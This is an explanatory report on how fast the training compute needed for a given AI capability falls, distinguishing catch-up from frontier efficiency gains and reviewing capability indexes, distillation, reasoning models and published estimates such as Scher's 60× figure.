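# Frontier and catch-up efficiency gains in AI, and the gap between leading and trailing developers

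## Why a given AI capability gets cheaper to reproduce

The first company to build an AI system with a new ability usually spends a great deal of money on it. A year or two later, other developers can reproduce that ability for a fraction of the cost. Meanwhile, the best systems keep improving, partly because of the same technical advances that lower this cost. The relationship between these two trends affects how long a leading company stays ahead, and how long governments and researchers have to prepare for a dangerous ability before many people can use it.

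The *frontier* is the highest capability that any AI system has reached by a given date. A *leading developer* has models at or near the frontier. A *trailing developer* reaches a level of capability after a leading developer has.

### From dollars to capability

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To train the model, a computer runs examples through it, measures how wrong the output is, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The total number of arithmetic operations used in training is the model's *training compute*, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (21 followed by 24 zeros).

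Developers pay for so much compute because models trained with more of it perform better across many kinds of task, and the improvement follows fairly regular curves known as scaling laws. Compute isn't sufficient, since a huge training run is also a hard engineering project that needs skilled people, but it is the easiest part of the cost to measure.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, split the path from money to capability into two steps. *Hardware price-performance* is the number of operations a dollar buys. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability a given number of operations yields, which depends on the training methods and the data. The cost of reaching some fixed level of capability is then a simple fraction:

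cost = operations needed ÷ operations per dollar

Better chips raise the bottom of the fraction and better methods shrink the top, so the two improvements multiply.

Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the price-performance of the graphics processors (GPUs) used for machine learning doubled about every two years. Specialization added to this gain, because chips that do arithmetic on shorter, less precise numbers can perform up to ten times as many operations per dollar.

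Algorithmic efficiency has improved faster, at least where researchers measured it early. The classic case is image classification, which means naming what is in a picture. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, fell by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019, a factor of more than 40 without any contribution from better chips. Erdil and Besiroglu extended the analysis to 2022 and found that the requirement halved every nine months. That rate is an average of uneven gains from separate inventions such as residual connections, which let a signal skip layers of a network and make deep networks easier to train.

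Pilz and colleagues give an example of how this lowers costs. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The two rates above roughly account for this drop. Over four years, hardware doubling every two years gives a factor of 4, and compute requirements halving every nine months gives a factor of about 40. Together they give a factor of about 160, compared with an actual drop of at least 200. The comparison is rough because each rate is an average over a different period, but it suggests that most of the saving came from methods rather than chips.

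The other example, OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, is closer to today's systems. It cost at least $4.6 million in rented computing time. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed it could deliver the same performance for a tenth of that. Mosaic was describing its own product, so its claim is weaker evidence than the ImageNet figures, but it implies a similar pace, with the cost falling a bit more than threefold per year.

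These are the costs of *training* a model, which can move quite differently from the price of *using* one. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected about 21,000 posted prices for AI services and found that the price of a given quality of model roughly halved each year over 2025 and 2026. However, the price per completed task stopped falling, because newer "reasoning" models produce far more text to reach an answer. A customer may therefore see no saving even while the cost of building an equally good model keeps dropping. Training cost is the more relevant measure of who can build a given model.

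### Who leads and who trails in late 2026

Anthropic leads in publicly available models at the start of December 2026. Its Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the December 3 comparison in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that the same model had set a record on Epoch AI's index the month before. OpenAI is close behind and leads on some tests. In a new ranking that the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published in late October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next. As Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with systems they kept private, so the true frontier is probably somewhat further along.

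The strongest trailing developer is Moonshot, a Chinese company whose Kimi K3.1 Pro leads among *open-weight models*, which matter a lot for the spread of capabilities. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines these as models whose trained weights anyone may download and run. Closed models such as Claude and GPT stay on the developer's servers, and customers can use them only through the developer's apps or an API, which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers.

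A developer that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Once weights are public, nobody can recall the copies. The fraction above also does not apply to someone who downloads the weights, because they get the capability without paying for any training.

That person doesn't get everything used to build the model. Lambert uses "open source" to mean that the training data and code are released along with the weights, and very few prominent models qualify. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, and none of them includes the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. An open-weight release therefore spreads one finished capability thoroughly, but the developer keeps some of the know-how for building the next one.

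News coverage often treats "open versus closed" and "Chinese versus American" as the same contest. It is easy to see why, since the best closed models are American and the best open-weight model is Chinese. But every combination exists, as the releases that Epoch AI, Artificial Analysis and Raschka track make clear:

| | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| American | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Ergo (Amazon), gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI), Gemma 4 31B (Google DeepMind) |
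| Chinese | Qwen3-Max, Qwen 3.6 Plus (Alibaba) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot), GLM-5.3 (Z.ai), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) |

OpenAI appears in both columns. A model can also change columns. Artificial Analysis tested Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, before Moonshot released the weights on November 4.

Restrictions on open weights and restrictions on China would affect different developers. A restriction on publishing weights would apply to Amazon as well as Moonshot, but not to Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max. A restriction on selling chips to China would affect Alibaba's closed and open models equally. The national difference is also largest in chips. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Developers with so much less hardware have a strong reason to work on algorithmic efficiency, which they can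 still improve.

### Two ways to score capability

Saying that one developer trails another, or that a capability has become cheaper, requires some measure of capability. These measures are usually based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Any single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because at first every model fails it and later every model aces it, and in both cases it can't separate a good model from a better one. Two organizations use different methods to combine many benchmarks into one number.

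The *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* is a weighted average of test scores. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5 covers nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge). If a test carries 15% of the weight, a model that gains 10 points on it gains 1.5 points on the index, whether the test is easy or hard.

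The drawback is that the result depends heavily on which tests are in the average, and the firm replaces tests as they become too easy for models. Scores from different versions of the index therefore can't go on the same trend line. When version 5 replaced version 4.3 in October, the gap between the top model and the best open-weight one widened from 3 points to 12. More than half of those 12 points come from just two tests, which together make up a quarter of the index. One is a set of scientific research tasks that was new to the index, and the other is a revised version of a difficult exam called Humanity's Last Exam. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored well below Claude Opus 5.5, the top scorer at the time, on both.

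The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) instead uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. If two students take different exams, their percentages aren't comparable. But if enough other students took both exams, a statistician can work out how much harder one was and put everyone on a common scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, describes how to apply this method to AI models.

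Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which is how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty level. The model's expected score is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When C equals D, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. More capable models score higher. Epoch AI illustrates the effect of the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, moving from an ECI of 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 39% to 59%. On ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope, the same move raises it from 25% to 72%. ARC-AGI therefore separates models well near its own difficulty but poorly far above or below it, while WeirdML separates them less sharply over a wider range.

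A computer looks for the values of C, D and α that best explain all the known scores together, currently on 41 benchmarks, so nobody sets the difficulties by hand. The procedure also gives a range of plausible values for each model, which shows that a lead of a point or two may mean little. Because it estimates all the values together, new results for other models can slightly shift a model's score.

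The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. When the index launched, Epoch AI noted that a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks a model could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take humans.

The ECI calculation uses no information about release dates or training compute, so analysts can use the index to compare capability with compute without circular reasoning. In Epoch AI's data, the original GPT-4 scores about 126. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores about 148, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In under three years, a trailing developer well exceeded GPT-4's score using a bit more than a quarter of GPT-4's training compute. Matching GPT-4 would presumably have taken even less.

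Both indexes inherit the weaknesses of their underlying benchmarks. Developers can tune a model to do well on known tests, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make their models look closer to the frontier than they are. In Zhu's work on prices, removing benchmarks that showed signs of contamination (test questions leaking into training data) barely changed the ranking of models, but it moved the estimated price decline by 0.49 log points a year, which is large next to the headline figure of 0.73. Any estimate of how far behind a developer is, or how fast a capability is getting cheaper, depends on the distances between models, which are much less robust than their ranking.

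Artificial Analysis has since added a second measure, the *Progress Index*, which is meant for comparisons over time and, like the ECI, is built with item response theory. Raschka's December comparison uses this index.

### Who gains when a capability gets cheaper

Suppose someone finds a training method that halves the compute needed to reach any level of capability. A model that used to cost $100 million now costs $50 million, so developers with budgets between those two figures can build it for the first time. Pilz and colleagues call this the *access effect*. A leading developer with $1 billion to spend also benefits, because it can now train a model that would have cost $2 billion before. They call this the *performance effect*, and it allows the leader to advance the frontier while followers reach its old level.

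The example assumes that everyone learns of the method at once and that it works equally well at every scale, but for real advances one of these assumptions is often false. A company may keep its best methods secret. Some techniques may pay off only in very large training runs. Others, such as training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, work only once the stronger model exists. A cheaper capability may therefore help the followers, the leader or both, and safety policy depends on who benefits. If the gains go mainly to followers, a dangerous capability will spread soon after it first appears, and a rule that covers only the most expensive training runs will miss a growing share of the models that have it. If the gains go mainly to the leader, new dangers will arrive sooner, but in the hands of a few companies that a government can find and that may have better models for defense than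 any attacker has.

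## Catch-up gains and frontier gains: definitions and hard cases

Discussions of "algorithmic progress" often use a single yearly rate both for how fast the compute needed to reach existing capabilities falls and for how fast better methods advance the frontier. One rate can describe both only if methods help small and large training runs equally, and many important methods don't.

### Defining the two gains

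Let C(q, t) be the least training compute needed to reach capability level q with the methods available at date t. "Methods" covers everything except the amount of compute, including the data, the model design and the training procedure.

A *catch-up gain* is a fall in C for a level that some model has already reached. Its size is a ratio:

catch-up gain = C(q, earlier date) ÷ C(q, later date)

If reaching a given capability level took 10²⁵ FLOP at first and 10²⁴ FLOP two years later, the catch-up gain over those two years is tenfold.

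A *frontier gain* occurs when better methods raise the best capability that developers can reach with the largest budgets, holding budget size fixed. A developer that spends ten times as much with unchanged methods will probably get a better model, but this isn't a frontier gain because the improvement comes from spending.

One of these is a ratio of compute and the other is a rise in capability, so comparing them takes a common unit. Let B be the largest budget and q\* the best level that the new methods reach with it. The size of the frontier gain is then the compute that the old methods would have needed to reach q\*, divided by B:

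frontier gain = C(q\*, earlier date) ÷ B

Now suppose a new method divides the required compute by the same factor k at every level, as the method that halved the required compute did in the earlier example. The catch-up gain is then k at every level. The frontier gain is also k, because a frontier developer that uses B units of compute reaches a level that would have required k × B with the old methods. If every method behaved like this, a single rate would describe both gains.

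On a graph of capability against compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, such a method shifts the whole curve to the left. But as Epoch AI's newsletter points out, a method can also change the curve's slope, and then the size of the gain depends on where on the curve we measure it.

### What separates them

Some methods help only in large training runs, so they raise the frontier but do little for a developer with a small budget. Other methods help only in small runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a paper reporting that data filtering, which removes low-quality text before training, improves small runs, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. If so, filtering would be a catch-up gain with no matching frontier gain.

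Unlike the developer with the best model, a trailing developer can also learn from stronger models through distillation, which means training its own model on their outputs.

Followers also know that the result is possible. The first developer may spend heavily on approaches that fail, without knowing whether any approach will work. Knowing that the result is possible doesn't change C, because C counts only the successful training run. But it lowers the cost of the research before that run and helps a follower get close to C sooner.

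An invented example shows how much the type of method matters. Suppose that with the old methods a run of 10²² FLOP scores 20 on some capability index, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. The leading developer can afford 10²⁶ FLOP and scores 60. A trailing developer can afford 10²⁴ FLOP and scores 40. Consider three new methods, each used on its own:

- Method A cuts the compute needed for any score to a quarter.
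- Method B makes the curve steeper. Above 10²² FLOP, each tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points instead of 10.
- Method C trains a model on the outputs of the existing 60-point model. It cuts the new model's compute thirtyfold for any score up to 55, and does nothing above that.

| | Saving at score 20 | Saving at score 40 | Saving at score 60 | Leader's new score | Trailing developer's new score |
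|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 4× | 4× | 4× | 66 | 46 |
| Method B | none | 2.2× | 4.6× | 68 | 44 |
| Method C | 30× | 30× | none | 60 | 55 |

Method A produces a catch-up gain and a frontier gain of equal size. The leader's new score of 66 would have taken 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the old methods, four times the leader's compute budget.

Method B is mainly a frontier gain. Without it, the leader would have needed 6.3 times its compute budget to score 68, while B reduces the compute needed to reach the trailing developer's old score by a factor of only 2.2. B also reduces the compute needed to reach the old frontier score of 60, but a developer needs about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to benefit from that saving.

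Method C is purely a catch-up gain. It narrows the trailing developer's gap to the leader from 20 points to about 5, whereas A leaves it at 20 and B widens it to 24.

### Why catch-up is easier to measure

Catch-up gains can be measured directly. When one developer trains a model and another later trains an equally good one with less compute, an analyst can divide the first model's training compute by the second's. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for the AlexNet result described earlier. They trained a series of newer image classifiers and counted the operations each needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

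C is hard to measure because it is the *least* compute that would do the job, and analysts see only the runs developers actually carried out, some of which were wasteful. In an extreme case from Epoch AI's newsletter, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. It is much more likely that Grok 4 used far more compute than it needed to, and that C hardly changed, than that C fell fivefold in a month. At that rate, C would fall by a factor of about 240 million in a year.

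A frontier gain is harder to measure because one of the two training runs being compared never happened. To find out how much improved methods contributed to the best model of 2018, someone would have had to train models with 2012 methods, adding compute until one performed as well. This would have been extremely expensive.

Hernandez and Brown defined a newer model's *effective compute* as the compute it would take to scale up older models until they matched its capability. Scaling up can include adding compute, parameters and the extra data a bigger model requires, along with some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". If better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of 10 at the scale in question, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOP.

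They also made a rough estimate of how much effective compute grew between 2012 and 2018. The compute in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, and the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 25-fold, so they multiplied the two to get a 7.5-million-fold increase. However, the 25-fold figure is a catch-up gain, measured at a level of performance that AlexNet reached in 2012, and the estimate applies it to the largest runs of 2018. This is right only if the new methods helped equally at both scales.

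Hernandez and Brown called this estimate speculative and thought 25 was probably too low. Catch-up gains for a capability can be measured only after some model has that capability, so they exclude whatever efficiency gains made the first such model possible. Their example is AlphaGo, the system that beat top human players at Go. Scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing method, to AlphaGo's level could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more, but no one ran that comparison.

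Researchers can use scaling laws to estimate the compute the missing run would have needed. They train a series of small models with the old methods, fit a curve to the results, and extend it until it reaches the newer model's performance. The compute at that point is an estimate of C for the old methods.

The estimate fails if the old methods plateau before reaching the capability level in question. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that algorithmic advances can enable qualitatively new capabilities as well as improve efficiency. If the old methods could not have reached that level with any amount of compute, the ratio is infinite, and it makes more sense to say that the new method made the capability possible.

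*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses "effective compute" differently, to mean the amount of research work that AI systems can do on a fixed stock of computers. That use concerns running trained models, whereas the term here refers to training them.

### How much past progress depended on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports scaling experiments on the move from LSTMs to Transformers after 2017, the largest change in the design of language models. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token, or word fragment, at a time and carries a running summary forward. A Transformer compares all the tokens in a passage with one another at once. The team trained small models of both types, with between about 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, on the same web text and tuned the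 learning rate separately for each design. They measured each model's loss, its error in predicting the next token in unseen text.

Some of this error is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. Gundlach and colleagues put the unavoidable part at 1.9, and found that the rest fell with compute along a power law:

loss − 1.9 = constant × compute^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so no single factor describes the Transformer's advantage. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times less to reach a better one. The fitted exponents imply that each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

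Smaller refinements behaved differently. The team built a "retro" Transformer that undid four changes introduced after 2017, such as newer ways of encoding word order. Separate tests of the four changes implied a combined saving of a factor of 3.55, but the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one, and the two had nearly the same exponent. Multiplying gains from separate tests can therefore overstate what the methods achieve together.

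The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers split a compute budget between a bigger model and more data. A well-known recipe from 2020 put too much of the budget into model size. The recipe wasted little compute at the scales where its designers tested it, but the waste grew as budgets did. A 2022 paper on a model called Chinchilla corrected the mistake.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's budget in 2023, and estimated a total gain over LSTMs of 3,360-fold at that scale. The move to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7, and everything else about 2.6. Because these factors multiply, they are best compared by their logarithms, and on that basis the first two, which depend on scale, supplied 88% of the total. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold,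 so someone training tiny models gained far less than large developers did from the same decade of research.

Epoch AI objects in its newsletter that the curves behind the larger number, 3,360, extend about five orders of magnitude past the experiments. In the paper's own sensitivity test, changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the result measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, lowers the estimate to 485 or raises it to 35,860. The experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, at least among small models, but the total at the scale of real language models is very uncertain.

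The finding also changes how to read older estimates. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) credited the Transformer with about 20% of all algorithmic gains over nine years, again measured in logarithms, compared with 72% in the later paper. The 2024 paper noted that its figure might be too low if the Transformer also made it easier to use more compute effectively.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* explains the problem with a thought experiment. Suppose everyone switches from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018, and then changes only the size of the training runs until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at the 2025 scale, a standard analysis would show a further tenfold algorithmic improvement during those seven years, even though no one improved an algorithm. In the notation above, C(q, t) stayed the same from 2018 to 2025, while developers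 moved to a part of the curve where the Transformer's advantage was larger.

A measured rate of progress can therefore depend heavily on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever-larger Transformers with a *mixture-of-experts* design, in which only part of the network is active for each token. The efficiency gain of this series appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it is a constant factor of 2, with no growth, when measured against ordinary Transformers.

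In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) studied the same question method by method. They call a method *compute-independent* if it helps about equally at all scales, and *compute-dependent* if its main benefits appear only with more compute. From published results, they estimated that the Transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50 and mixture-of-experts by a factor of 7 to 11, and classified both as compute-dependent. Their compute-independent examples saved less compute. Rotary embeddings (a way of encoding word order) and layer normalization (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range) each reduce it by a factor of about 1.7.

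They also tested two small language models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained a baseline version of each for 50,000 steps and counted how many steps a version with the new method needed to reach the same loss. Layer normalization, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention, a faster implementation of attention, together made the smaller model 3.48 times as efficient. Two compute-dependent methods, which simplify how a Transformer compares tokens, made the smaller model less efficient, with factors of 0.67 and 0.52. In the larger model, those factors rose to 0.93 and 0.96.

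This fits the proposed distinction only loosely. Neither compute-dependent method saved any compute in the larger model, so the tests show only that the penalty shrank. Both methods also finished that run with a lower loss than the baseline, which is hard to reconcile with factors below 1. And the combined saving from the "compute-independent" methods fell from 3.48 to 1.80 when the model roughly doubled in size. If that decline continued, these methods would be more useful for catching up than for advancing the frontier. The tests covered only two model sizes, both tiny by current standards, so it is impossible to tell whether it would.

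Still, the literature estimates agree with Gundlach and colleagues that the biggest gains have depended on scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), an essay by one of the co-authors, estimates that perhaps 99% of historical gains came from compute-dependent methods. Mixture-of-experts may also be compute-dependent. Gundlach and colleagues treated it as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought cites two other papers that estimate much larger savings, which grow with compute.

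One good reason not to treat this as a law is that developers may have found methods that favor scale because they were scaling up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers with a fixed amount of compute might look for better ways to use small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

The other is data, on which Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments. The 2026 essay *pretraining progress is mostly data* compares older and newer model designs and datasets, and points to better data as the larger source of recent gains. Epoch AI's newsletter also notes that models recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little, which is hard to explain with methods that need ever more compute.

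*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzes 809 language models released between 2022 and early 2025 and attributes 80–90% of frontier models' performance to training compute. This can look like evidence that methods contribute little at the frontier. Methods mattered much more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell about 50-fold.

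But the 80–90% figure is a share, and compute in the top-scoring models grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period. Compute would therefore account for most of the total even if better methods had made those models many times more efficient. The statistical model also assumes that shared improvements in methods multiply effective compute by the same factor at every scale, so it can't show whether they helped large runs more or less than small ones.

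Developers don't all have the same methods at the same time, which complicates the idea of "the methods of date t". In the same study, Mertens and colleagues estimate that some developers get up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that a leading company may keep some innovations from spreading. When a company has a secret method, C is lower for that company than for everyone else. A frontier gain may therefore be available to its inventor years before it becomes a catch-up gain for anyone.

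### A small model distilled from a large one

Companies often train a large model and then distill a smaller, cheaper one from it. Epoch AI's newsletter describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of a language model called BERT while using only 3% of its training compute. This is a roughly thirtyfold catch-up gain at a capability level slightly below BERT's. It isn't a frontier gain, because DistilBERT does not outperform BERT.

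However, distillation can look like a frontier gain from outside. If a company keeps the large teacher model private and releases only the small one, the public sees a record score from a surprisingly cheap training run. The newsletter's author thinks there is some chance that OpenAI distilled its reasoning model o3 partly from the larger GPT-4.5. OpenAI did release GPT-4.5, but if a teacher stayed private, outsiders would have no way to notice that the cost of training it was missing.

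The compute needed to produce a distilled model depends on whether the teacher's training is counted. If training BERT takes 100 units of compute, distilling it into DistilBERT takes 3. A developer starting with nothing therefore needs 103 units to produce DistilBERT, slightly more than for BERT alone, while a developer that already has BERT needs only 3. A company that trains one teacher and distills ten such models from it uses 130 units in total, or 13 per distilled model.

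For questions about the spread of a capability, the relevant number is 3, because the teacher already exists and a follower doesn't have to pay for it again. The follower does have to pay for the teacher's outputs, and it needs access to them. If the teacher's owner cuts off that access, the cost returns to that of building the model without a teacher. Estimating how easily a capability could spread therefore requires two values of C, one with access to existing models and one without.

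Estimates of how fast methods alone can advance AI should include the compute used to train the teacher model. Suppose a forecaster wants to know how much better the best models would get if the largest training budgets stopped growing. Counting DistilBERT as a thirtyfold improvement would badly mislead them, because that saving depended on a larger training run that had already taken place. It would also mislead someone judging whether a trailing country could keep progressing if the leaders disappeared.

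It makes sense for a company to count the teacher's compute once in its own accounts and divide it among all the models that benefit, but published compute figures usually cover only the student. Some researchers try to exclude distilled models from their data, which moves their estimates toward the compute needed without a teacher, but developers don't always disclose which models they distilled.

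### Reasoning models and compute at the time of use

Reasoning training teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. The switch was both a frontier gain and a catch-up gain by the definitions above, because it raised the best scores available at the time and let smaller models reach scores that had previously required larger ones.

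However, C counts only training compute, and reasoning models use more compute for each answer, so part of the apparent saving is compute that has moved from training to answering. In an invented example, an ordinary model might require 10²⁵ FLOP to train and 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer, while an equally capable reasoning model requires 10²⁴ FLOP to train and 10¹⁶ FLOP per answer. The reasoning model uses less compute in total until each model has produced a billion answers, and more after that.

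A company with hundreds of millions of users would pass that point quickly and might see no saving. A criminal group that needs only a few thousand answers would never reach it, so the group would keep nearly all of the tenfold saving. Training compute is therefore a reasonable measure of cost when studying misuse by small groups. To compare the economics of large AI services, an analyst should also count the compute used to run the models, or compare only models that use a similar amount of compute per answer.

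It is also unclear whether reasoning training helps large models more than small ones. This training rewards successful attempts, so a model that almost never succeeds gets almost no rewards to learn from. Forethought adds that small models seem to stop improving at a much lower level than large ones, and thinks the gains probably depend on scale. But no one has published a curve relating these gains to compute, as researchers have for the gains from the Transformer.

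### Cheap models that free compute for the next frontier run

A catch-up gain can also advance the frontier indirectly. For example, a company might have 100 units of compute and use 20 for small models and 80 for its next frontier model. If a new method halves the compute needed for the small models but does nothing for large ones, the company can move 10 units to the frontier run, which grows from 80 to 90.

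The resulting model will probably be a bit better because its training budget is larger. The method is still only a catch-up gain, because the best model the company could train with 80 units is no better than before. The twofold saving on small models enlarged the frontier run by only an eighth, so the improvement at the frontier is much smaller than the gain that produced it.

In a passage that Josephson quotes, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the broader claim that "the gains in cost efficiency end up entirely devoted to training smarter models". The claim concerns methods that also work in the largest training runs. A company that finds a twofold saving from such a method can double its effective compute without moving resources from anything else, so the method is a frontier gain from the start.

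## How fast each kind of gain has been

The compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year, according to estimates reported in *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. If a model first took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, matching it two years later would take about 10²⁴ FLOP at the 3× rate and about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP at the 60× rate.

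Some of this spread is statistical noise, and some comes from researchers measuring different things. Most estimates describe catch-up gains. The few that concern frontier gains depend on stronger assumptions.

### Language models from 2012 to 2023

The most familiar figure, about 3× a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. They collected over 400 evaluations of language models on standard collections of text and used the 231 for which they had the model's number of parameters N, amount of training text D, release date, and loss on unseen text.

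They started from a scaling law in which loss falls as N and D grow:

loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

They then treated each newer model as if it had more parameters (N) and more data (D) than it did. These "effective" quantities grow exponentially with the release date, at the rates that best fit the data. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, adding the two growth rates gives the growth rate of effective compute.

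The paper found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, a gain of 2.8× a year. The interval around that estimate, which pools many variants of the statistical model, is 2 to 22 months, or 1.5× to 64× a year. The paper's first version used a single preferred variant and gave a narrower interval of about 5 to 14 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* quotes 2–6× a year from a 2024 study, which matches the narrower interval and makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

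The estimate covers only pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out everything developers do afterwards, including reasoning training. It also assumes that better methods help equally at every scale. Ho and colleagues warned against relying on this assumption. Their rate implies a 22,000-fold saving from 2014 to 2023, but they found no saving as large as 10,000-fold in their data.

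### The least compute at each capability level

Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he measured catch-up gains among models released from 2023 to 2025. His method is simpler than Ho's:

1. Take estimates of training compute from Epoch AI, and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time was an average of ten benchmarks.
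2. Pick a score, such as 20, and list every model that reached it, in order of release.
3. Keep the first model, and after that only models that used less compute than every earlier one on the list.
4. Plot the compute of these models against their release dates, with compute on a logarithmic scale, and fit a straight line. The slope gives the yearly fall in compute at that score.
5. Repeat for other scores, in steps of five, and combine the slopes.

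The slopes vary enormously, as a few of the twelve levels show:

| Score | Models on the line | Period they cover | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8.6× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210× |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26× |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2.1× |

The median across levels is 16× a year. Scher also took a weighted mean of the slopes, choosing the weights by judgment and giving zero weight to levels with only two models on the line. That gave 57×, which he rounded to 60× in the title.

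The median is a better summary than the weighted mean, which depends heavily on a single level. Removing the line at 45, which covers less than seven months, lowers the mean from 57× to about 25× but barely changes the median. Scher's own estimate, after considering other research, is about 20× a year, which is also well below the title's figure. He gives an 80% chance that the rate lies between 2× and 200×.

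As a check, he compared two Alibaba models that were among the most efficient of their time. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, scored higher and took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, an elevenfold drop. At 57× a year, the faster of his two figures, that drop should take 7.1 months, so the pair is consistent with even the faster rate.

However, the newer model is a reasoning model and the older one isn't. It generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older model, and Scher estimated that this cost about $38 instead of $3.40. So while the training compute fell elevenfold, the cost of running the tests rose about elevenfold. Scher also compared the base models, before reasoning training, and found them very close in capability, so most of the saving in training compute was apparently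 already there.

### Objections to the 60× figure

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, challenged the analysis in the comments, and Scher replied.

Shah's first objection was that a few wasteful models drove the results, much as comparison with Grok 4 made GPT-5 look like a breakthrough in efficiency. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 have a reputation for using a lot of compute to make up for mediocre methods. Shah suggested reporting one rate for catching up to models like these and another for catching up to GPT, Claude or Gemini.

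Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16×, but the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44×. Shah accepted that the original objection was wrong, but noted that removing two data points had still changed the mean significantly.

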